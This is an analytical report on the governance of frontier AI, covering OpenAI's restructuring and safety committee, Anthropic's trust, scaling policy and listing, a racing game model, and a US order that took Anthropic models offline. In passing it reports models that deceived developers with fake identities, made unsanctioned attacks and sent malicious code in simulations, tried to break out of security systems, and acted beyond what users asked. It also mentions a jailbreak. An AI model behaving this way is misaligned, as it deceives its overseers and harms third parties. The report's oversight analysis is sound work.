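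Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened her review of OpenAI's restructuring on 9 October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. She worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its first plan and announced that the nonprofit would control the new corporation. In September, after several young people who had used ChatGPT died, the two attorneys general warned the board that its charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that they would enforce this requirement, according to MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025). In late October they agreed not to object to the restructuring.

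The two attorneys general could block a corporate transaction, but they could not license a model or forbid a training run. OpenAI needed the deal because its nonprofit status had made it hard to raise capital and pay employees in shares, as the Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett explains in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The states could therefore seek conditions on matters that had little to do with shares, such as who may stop a model. No attorney general has this leverage over Google, Meta or Anthropic, because none of them was ever a charity.

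Frazier argues that even OpenAI's structure should not depend on two state officials. He says attorneys general no longer have the resources or political will to hold large companies to account, and that different states may enforce different rules. He wants Congress to create a federal charter for frontier laboratories and approve their structures. Frazier wrote before the final terms were set, and the two states coordinated well enough to extract similar promises. His point about resources is harder to answer, because someone has to keep checking whether OpenAI honors those promises.

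### The terms of October 2025

Under the California memorandum, the nonprofit holds special Class N shares in the new corporation. The nonprofit's board alone appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them. According to Stokel-Walker, the nonprofit owns only 26 per cent of the business, so its control depends entirely on the Class N shares. The board may surrender these shares, but it must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to any change of control.

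On safety and security, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit also keeps the Safety and Security Committee, a group of its directors who oversee how OpenAI develops and deploys models. The committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. A separate contract must give it an "effective approval right" over what the corporation does about safety and security. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the corporation, but he may attend all its board meetings and receives the information its directors get.

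It is unclear how far these powers extend before a release. The memorandum names halting a release as the committee's strongest measure. Since the committee also oversees "model development", its approval right might cover training runs or internal deployment, which outsiders know least about. But Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not published the contract or explained publicly what it considers a safety and security decision.

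The agreement also required that, within a year, one more director besides Kolter serve only on the nonprofit's board. A majority of the corporation's directors must be independent, but the corporation's board decides who qualifies. The corporation's senior managers must be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter. The office can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review a change of control or of mission. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

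Under these terms, the attorneys general can ask questions and go to court, but they cannot stop a model themselves. Jennings said in Delaware Public Media's *Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures* that she was "not shy" about suing, and California sued OpenAI in 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. The attorneys general get their information largely from the company. Bonta's office said in the memorandum that it was relying solely on what OpenAI had told it.

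Not For Private Gain, which had campaigned against the restructuring, reviewed each of the terms in September 2026. The table gives its findings on the terms that matter most for the committee, updated to include one later appointment.

| Commitment | What the public knew |
|---|---|
| Contract giving the committee an approval right | OpenAI had not published it |
| Staff and resources for the nonprofit | No known staff for overseeing the corporation, and no chief executive |
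| A second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board | Paul Christiano joined in September 2026 |
| Yearly public report on progress towards the mission | None yet; the first was due soon |
| Regular meetings with the attorney general's office | Nothing about their timing or content |

The nonprofit was supposed to supervise the corporation's directors, but the two boards had almost the same members. Until Christiano's appointment, every nonprofit director except Kolter sat on both. Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026 run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for people in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The rule that they consider only the mission is supposed to prevent this, but an outsider can hardly tell whether a director followed it.

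Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI, attends the corporation's board meetings as a non-voting observer. His appointment meets Delaware's condition that two of the nonprofit's directors not sit on the corporation's board. California's wording differs slightly, referring to a "current" nonprofit director, which might mean someone who already held a seat in 2025. It matters more that Christiano and Kolter are still a small minority on the nonprofit's board, which appoints the corporation's directors.

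### Who decides on a release

OpenAI's safety decisions start with its own staff and reach the committee last. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend approval, further testing or stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The chief executive, Altman, or someone designated in his place makes the final decision, Stokel-Walker writes. The committee can then intervene.

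The staff's checks depend on two thresholds. A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A "Critical" model could create new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI also requires safeguards during its development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

The committee's members are part-time directors who depend on the company for the evidence they review. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in 2026 that the corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organization. He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to describe the committee's role. Still, that is an odd description of the body that can overrule the company on safety.

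OpenAI last revised the framework in April 2025, before the restructuring, so it doesn't mention the committee's power to halt a release. Not For Private Gain adds that OpenAI had intended to work out safeguards for Critical models before any model reached that level. In August 2026 the company was still rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cyberattack.

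The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published for regulators in May 2026, is narrower than the Preparedness Framework, and it is the one California can enforce with fines. It applies mainly to released models, and to internal ones only in some cases. It also omits the Preparedness Framework's commitment to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level. OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as the place for practices that go beyond the law, which is reasonable, but the strictest promises may therefore be the ones no state can enforce. Under the newer document, material updates go to the committee "for oversight", with no mention of its approval.

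In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the possible breach was embarrassing because the law mainly requires a company to choose its own safety plan and be honest about following it. The group also argued that if OpenAI found its own rules unclear, it should have clarified them before the release. The attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

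### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued to hold OpenAI to its mission without relying on the board or the states, and the case, Musk v. Altman, went to trial in April and May 2026. He claimed that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had abandoned the charitable mission to enrich insiders, Piedmont Exedra reported. He testified that he had supported a for-profit entity, but not one that overshadowed the nonprofit. He wanted tens of billions of dollars in damages, a reversal of the 2025 restructuring, and the removal of Altman and Brockman, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. OpenAI replied that he was trying to damage a competitor of his AI company, xAI.

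The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). He lost because he had sued too late, so the court dismissed the claims without ruling on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

In principle, Musk's lawsuit was the most powerful check anyone has tried to use against OpenAI, since a win could have replaced its leaders and undone its structure. But it was poorly suited to controlling a model. OpenAI changed its original structure in steps over several years, and a donor who waits to see the result may run out of time to sue. A private plaintiff also has his own motives, which the other side will raise before the jury. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told the lawyers that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Even if Musk had won, the court would have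 decided only what OpenAI owed to a charity and its donors.

The suit did force people to answer questions under oath. Much of what outsiders know about the Safety and Security Committee comes from Kolter's testimony on 12 May.

### Two requests for delay

Kolter told the court that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that its requests for more data before a final review had ended up delaying a model on many other occasions. He said the company had not resisted.

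Rosenbacke and colleagues would not count a stop authority as real until someone had used or tested it, and the committee has used its authority to some extent. But Kolter described requests that management accepted. As far as the public knows, the committee has never ordered a halt against the wishes of Altman and his staff, which is the situation the attorneys general had in mind when they wrote the power into the agreements. OpenAI also has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long, or whether the delays happened before or after October 2025.

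On 28 September 2026, four months after Kolter testified, OpenAI confirmed a newspaper report that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them.

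OpenAI has not named the person who decided to scrap Astra 6.1. Under its framework, Altman or someone standing in for him would decide, on the advisory group's recommendation. Jain gave the reasons in public but may not have made the decision, and no public account mentions the committee. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes the decision as "seemingly unilateral", meaning that no government or other outsider appears to have required it.

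The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's management can turn down a product it wants to sell. OpenAI announced it the day before its annual developers' conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. To the suspicion that OpenAI was only trying to attract interest, Jackson replies that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. He still thinks it reckless to leave such decisions to companies, because a competitor, or OpenAI itself next time, may choose differently.

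The same process had approved GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, which it judged sufficient. It called the model its most aligned to date. In one test, GPT-6 Astra never tried to break into the surrounding security systems, whereas an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried in 56 per cent of runs. On the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It had created fake identities to deceive developers and sent malicious code to open-source projects. The model often seemed to realise that it was in a simulation, though it also attacked targets it had described as real. The two sets of tests measured different things, so their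 results don't strictly contradict each other, but the people deciding on the release had seen much more reassuring results than the institute later found.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra late, after training it and testing it internally, so the decision kept the model from customers but did nothing about the risks of building it. Jain said the company wants development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it to users", but has an "extremely high bar" for what it ships, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. OpenAI kept the underlying base model and planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on it.

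## Anthropic's trust, safety policy and stock market listing

Anthropic's seven founders all worked at OpenAI before starting the company. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI's business now is, but it has no parent charity. An independent body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust picks most of its directors.

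### How the trust works

The law does not make the directors of a public benefit corporation answerable to the public. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives this as the reason for adding the trust. The trust has places for five trustees, who have no financial interest in the company, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. It is a purpose trust, meaning that the trustees manage property for a stated aim rather than for named people. The property is a special class of stock, Class T, which pays nothing but lets the trustees elect directors.

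The trust gained its power in stages. In 2023 the trustees chose one of five directors and were to choose a second and third as time passed or Anthropic raised more money, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. They were also entitled to advance notice of some major corporate actions. The board now has seven seats, and Stokel-Walker writes that the trust can appoint and remove four of the directors. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, dates the trust's board majority to 14 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

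The trustees cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, or any other employee, a spokesperson told TheWrap for *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. To stop a release, they would have to replace directors who refused to act and then rely on the new ones to overrule management. This would take time, and under Anthropic's policy the trustees usually hear about a risk decision after Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer have made it. The trust is therefore badly placed to prevent a reckless release, though it could respond by changing who oversees the next one. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought a crisis like OpenAI's could still happen at Anthropic.

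It is also unclear who would act if the trustees became lax. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, notes that a purpose trust has no beneficiaries who can sue. Anthropic's legal advisers have said that the company can sue, and so can stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. Stockholders might sue if the trustees cost them money, but they have little reason to sue them for allowing a dangerous model that is profitable.

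### Who votes after the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after a sale that raised $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. The prospectus, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public, sets out five classes of stock. The table is based on International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*.

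| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | One per share | Yes |
| F | A company made up of the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |
| E | Other employees | A narrow set of issues | No |
| N | Strategic partners, such as Google and Amazon | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

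The single Class F share keeps its 50.1 per cent of the vote even if Anthropic issues more stock. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so any four of the seven can decide a general shareholder vote, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Public investors can therefore own much of the company and still be unable to elect any director against the founders' wishes.

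Changing the trust is harder, because several parties have to agree. Under the 2023 terms, trustees and stockholders could amend it together, and a large enough majority of stockholders could do so without the trustees. Fortune (2026) called this investor power a "kill switch" in June. The listing moved some of that power to people inside the company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can now overrule the trust if they act together. The employees' votes on such matters depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity.

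If fewer than three founders remain in their joint company for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the Class F and Class E shares disappear. The trust would then be much stronger. For now, the founders can check its power and have a say in choosing directors. Because the trust elects a majority of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the requirement to have an independent nominating committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic has used the exemption to put Dario's sister Daniela Amodei, its president, on the nominating committee. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

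Stokel-Walker found that the prospectus does not make clear who decides whether to release a dangerous model, and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier told him he had seen no "explicit mandate" for management to defer to the board. The clearest answer is in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which gives the decision to Amodei and one of his employees. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary from July 2026, argues that Anthropic's policy, customers, computing partners, future public shareholders and trust all lack the means to hold back the release of the next model.

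### The promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each with protections that Anthropic had to have in place before its models became capable enough to need them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not meet the next level's requirements in time. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

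The promise was stricter than most of what governments required then or require now, because it covered training as well as release. But Anthropic decided for itself whether it had met the conditions, and it could rewrite them. It made three smaller revisions in 2024 and 2025, then on 24 February 2026 issued version 3.0, which removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. The new version has recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for safety work, and rules for writing risk reports and having outsiders review them. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

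Anthropic said it narrowed its safety pledge partly because the industry had not reached the agreement about risks that the company had hoped for, according to *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026). Firstpost reported that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member who objected to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

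The board member's phrase comes from the story of Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens. A promise to pause has the same purpose. It only matters when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage, and strong competitors create that disadvantage. If competition is a good enough reason to drop the promise, the promise could never have held in the situation it was made for. Anthropic answers that the situation had also changed in another way, because in 2023 it could hope that others would adopt the same rule, and by 2026 it could see that they had not.

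Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself, according to the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. In October, Nathan Calvin listed the new policy among nine reasons to question what kind of company Anthropic was. He also pointed out that the company had written a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules on internal deployment.

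Amodei answered Calvin with a list of his own, which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. It includes supporting California's SB 53, delaying Mythos, filtering out biological questions so aggressively that it annoyed users, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Thezvi accepts that Anthropic sacrificed a good deal by making these choices, though he thinks circumstances forced some of them. The list is fair evidence that the company will give up revenue for safety. But most items concern who may use a model or what it may answer, while Calvin complained about how fast Anthropic builds the next one.

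The day before the shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement titled "MisAnthropic", which called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The center accused the company of using its reputation to win over investors, employees and the public while retreating from its commitments and racing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better versions of themselves. It also alleged that Anthropic had tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York. The signatories included people who want AI to advance faster and people who want it to slow down. Judea Pearl, a winner of the Turing Award in computing, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Anthropic's competitor xAI, both signed.

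Anthropic's own documents support two of these charges. The company dropped the commitment, and its prospectus describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each Claude helps to make the next. In September Claude accounted for more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions, Mint reported. The documents do not establish the charge of bad faith. Anthropic had answered similar criticism that month, when a researcher resigned in protest. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes its claim to "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". The company also said its scaling policy set out when to slow development, which overstated the policy because it no longer bound Anthropic to pause alone.

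### Who pulls a company towards profit

Oliver Hart, a Nobel laureate in economics, was another signatory. He and Luigi Zingales had coined the term "amoral drift" for public companies' tendency to shed their social commitments over time. Suppose a bidder offers shareholders $10 a share above the market price and plans to scrap an expensive safety practice. A woman with 100 shares would gain $1,000 by selling. She might be willing to give up $50,000 to preserve the practice, but if her shares have a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the outcome, the expected value to her of keeping them is only five cents. She therefore sells, as do others like her. If directors foresee this, they drop the practice themselves before a bidder can.

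Founders who want to prevent this usually take power away from shareholders, for example by giving some shares extra votes or letting a foundation choose the board. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic did so but remained exposed, because they had given large stakes in their future profits to people and companies they could not do without. These "superstakeholders", as the chapter calls them, include employees paid in shares and technology companies that both invest in a laboratory and supply its computing power. They can get their way without votes, as OpenAI's staff and Microsoft did in 2023. The chapter predicts that Anthropic will drift too.

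The listing closes the route that Hart and Zingales described, because no bidder can buy control of Anthropic while the founders keep their 50.1 per cent. The company also warns investors that its mission may lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. The chapter's own argument holds up better, because the people who vote the Class F share, which itself pays nothing, are among the largest superstakeholders. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder held between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares at the end of September. A $10 change in the share price therefore changes each founder's paper wealth by about $2.4 billion.

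The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the founders have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity. The pledge weakens the motive of personal wealth, though the value of the remaining fifth still moves by nearly $500 million with each $10 change in the share price. It also gives the founders a charitable motive to raise the share price, because the more their shares are worth, the more good they can expect to do by giving them away. Employees who pledge shares have the same motive, and their votes on the trust rise with their pledges.

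Suppliers have a financial claim on Anthropic regardless of their voting rights. The company owes around $450 billion under cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years, and it cannot cancel most of them. That averages $45 billion to $64 billion a year, compared with revenue of $35 billion in the twelve months to September. Revenue was growing fast, and at mid-year the company had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough on its own to cover these payments for two or three years. Anthropic could afford to pause for a few months but not to fall behind for years, because its customers might leave and it would still owe the payments.

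The timing of the policy change fits the theory only loosely. Anthropic dropped the pause seven weeks before the trust's appointees became a majority of the board, so the change is weak evidence of how a board with that majority would behave. Employees don't always push in one direction either. More than 1,000 people at leading AI companies, many of whom presumably owned shares, signed a petition asking the American government to help "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". But they asked for a slowdown that would apply to every company, which would hurt their own employer much less than slowing down alone. The veto Ferreras would give workers inside each firm would only let them slow their own employer.

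### The call to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay arguing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that he had thought a slowdown made little sense when people proposed one in 2023, because models then could not act coherently on their own or carry out serious cyberattacks. He now feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet. He wrote that an extra year or two before AI reached "critical levels" could substantially reduce the risk if companies used the time to improve alignment.

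The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Altman wrote "I agree with Dario", and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought that "the direction is correct" but that the details needed work. He had already proposed an industry standards body that would test frontier models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown.

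Amodei and Altman promised much less than they endorsed. Amodei's plan had three parts, but Anthropic committed to only the first unilaterally, which was to give outside evaluators the access that employees have. Altman made the same promise. Amodei also said that pacing "does not mean halting model training" and that any slowdown had to take account of competition. In February, he and Hassabis had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Anthropic takes the same position in its prospectus, as thezvi reads it: the company will accept the evaluators, but the other two parts have to apply across the industry.

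Help from regulators was uncertain. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* noted that antitrust officials might object if competitors agreed to limit their development. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), President Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "hoax" meant to help China, and several specialists thought the companies were seeking political influence and investors' favor. The companies' motives matter less if their reasoning is sound, which a simple game theory model can test.

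### Why each firm races

Two hypothetical firms, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. If both slow down, each scores 0. If only one races, it gains 3 from its lead and the other loses 2. If either firm races, dangerous AI arrives sooner, which lowers both firms' scores by 2. In the table, the first number is A's score and the second is B's.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 0, 0 | −4, 1 |
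| A races | 1, −4 | −2, −2 |

Racing is better for A whatever B does. A scores 1 instead of 0 if B slows, and −2 instead of −4 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and score −2, though both would prefer the 0 they would get if both slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It helps explain what the leaders did in September, because a chief executive can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first.

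If A has an ideal board that makes it slow down regardless of what B does, B does better by racing, so the result is the top right-hand cell. Dangerous AI arrives as soon as it would have if both had raced, and B, which lacks such a board, builds it. Perfect control over one firm therefore does not delay dangerous AI. This is a serious problem for the claim that control over the firm comes first, because it arises even if nobody at A is greedy or careless. Trustees who cared only about humanity might tell A to race if they thought its models would be safer than B's. Calvin's list includes a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place".

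The model assumes that one racing firm is as dangerous as two. If two are more dangerous, A's restraint does some good. The model also treats the choice as all or nothing, whereas OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August without waiting for anyone else. A company loses little of its position in such a short pause, but the table covers the slowdown of a year or two that Amodei proposed.

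The result also depends on how much of the danger the firms count as their own loss. If that loss rises from 2 to 4, a firm that races alone scores 3 − 4 = −1, less than the 0 it would get if both slowed down. Slowing down is now the best reply to a competitor that slows down. Racing is still the best reply to one that races, since −4 is better than −6, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects of the other. With these numbers, A should slow down if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to do so. The firms would then need good information about each other more than they would need punishments.

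Amodei's warnings suggest that he thinks a catastrophe would do great harm, and outside evaluators with access to each laboratory could give companies some of the confidence in one another that they would need to slow down voluntarily. But a company can lose no more than it is worth, and the public would bear the rest of the damage. Anthropic told investors that the damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure. Companies may therefore give the danger too little weight, in which case a slowdown would require a law or an enforceable agreement.

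Either one would still depend on somebody at each laboratory to leave chips idle or put off a training run, and to report truthfully that they had done so. In the first version of the game, a firm that joins an agreement and secretly races scores 1 instead of 0, so the temptation to cheat remains. Cheating would be easiest during training and internal deployment, where outsiders see least. A body that tested models only before release, as Hassabis proposed, could miss it. If directors or trustees could be relied on to refuse to let their firm cheat, other firms would have more reason to comply, so good control over each firm is more useful once there is an agreement.

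Neither Anthropic's trust nor OpenAI's safety committee has clear power over the pace of training. An agreement to slow down would also have to limit the use of AI to build better AI, which thezvi describes as the core of the business plan Anthropic presented to investors. He says the company told them it would lose to its competitors if it failed at this.

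## The US government order that took Anthropic's models offline

On 12 June 2026, a letter from the US Department of Commerce led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer in the world. Fable 5 stayed off for 19 days. As far as the public knows, neither Anthropic's trust nor OpenAI's safety committee has ever forced management to withdraw a model, as the department did.

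### The release and the letter

Federal testers had worked with Fable 5 before its public release. By May, five large laboratories had agreed to give early model access to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small testing office in the Commerce Department, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The agreements were voluntary. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that the laboratories also supplied versions with weaker safeguards for testing.

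Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse, especially for cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

Within three days the government learned of a reported jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The report came from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The main account of what followed comes from David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein summarizes that account in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), writing that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. In its public statement of 12 June,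 Anthropic does not mention such a request, but it disputes that the finding was serious enough to justify a recall.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It barred the company from giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model without a licence, inside or outside the United States. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally.

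The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic disabled both models for all users within hours because, it says, it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where a customer is, but the letter covered a French engineer in Boston as well as one in Paris. Anthropic could not realistically have collected passports from hundreds of millions of people in an hour and a half, and if it had guessed, each wrong guess might have been an illegal export. It left its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, running. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect citizenship data, which could make a narrower shutdown possible next time.

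### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. It allowed certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The letter did not exempt Fable 5. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. It restored Mythos 5 only for a set of American organizations and continued to consult the government about its other partners, even though the formal controls had ended.

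Anthropic had by then trained a new filter to block the reported jailbreak, though the filter also made its models refuse harmless coding requests more often. It also promised to let designated government partners test important new models and their safeguards before a broad release, with Anthropic's engineers available to help. It said it would tell officials promptly about serious jailbreaks and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic presents these as its own commitments and does not call them conditions for lifting the controls. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the result as a "fragile truce".

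Anthropic says researchers at the federal testing center examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is right, the department had shut down Fable 5 over safeguards that its own specialists rated highly. The specialists may still have thought the gap worth closing, but their opinion makes it less clear what standard Fable 5 had failed.

### What an is-informed letter can do

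The United States controls exports of sensitive goods and technology under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the rules, and normally changes them by publishing a proposal and inviting comments. It can bypass this process by sending a company an "is-informed" letter, which tells the company that it needs a licence for particular exports, effective immediately. The bureau had used such letters to stop Nvidia and others from selling advanced chips to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* calls the June letter the first known use of this authority on AI models.

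The letter to Anthropic cited two legal grounds. One section of the Act lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation lets the bureau require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department therefore had to cite a recognized kind of risk, but it did not have to prove the risk to anyone before the ban took effect.

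Lawyers found several weak points in the order, although its coverage of foreign employees was not new. Export law already treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But a customer who uses Fable 5 over the internet never receives the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, which stay on the company's servers. The bureau had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under the law, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it. Mayer Brown adds that nobody had used the rule on military intelligence, which names specific countries, to require licences for foreigners from every country.

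Rozenshtein nevertheless considers the legal framework "facially plausible". The government could argue that some of the model's output is itself controlled technology, such as information needed to carry out a cyberattack. A ban on all foreign access would then depend on whether Anthropic's filters were good enough to stop that output, which was the point in dispute.

A company that receives such a letter can apply for a licence, negotiate or sue. Suing is difficult because the Act exempts decisions under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A challenger has to argue that the department exceeded its statutory powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued, claiming among other things that the department had exceeded its statutory powers. The department lifted the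 controls within days of the first reports of the suit, which removed most of what Legion wanted a court to undo. Anthropic negotiated, and HSF Kramer thinks other companies may find that faster too.

Anthropic had little choice but to obey the letter, because a wilful violation of the Act can bring up to 20 years in prison. The heaviest penalty in the state AI laws, by comparison, is a fine of a few million dollars.

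### One company and two named models

The letter named a company and its models. It used none of the triggers in the state laws or the Carnegie proposal, and set no threshold for training compute, spending or revenue. The department could send a similar letter to Alder, the invented developer that none of the three state laws covers, or to tiny Birch, and neither could avoid it by keeping a training run just under a limit.

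The same feature lets an official treat similar companies differently. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to place the same controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. If several companies sell models with the same dangerous ability, withdrawing one model mostly sends its users to the others. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could instead publish technical criteria that apply to every developer. That would be model-based regulation, and officials would have to solve its measurement problems.

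The letter supports placing legal duties on the firm, because officials could not take the models offline themselves. It also weakens the case for treating control of the firm as the top priority, at least for a model already on sale, because the government overruled Anthropic's management in a single evening.

The order does not show how well the power works on a company determined to resist. Anthropic disagreed in public but complied at once, and it had been asking for regulation. Days earlier, Amodei had argued in an essay that government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky. The public shutdown was also easy to verify, because millions of people would have noticed if Fable 5 had kept answering questions. Few outsiders would know whether a foreign engineer was still using it inside the company.

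### The order on testing and the delay of GPT-5.6

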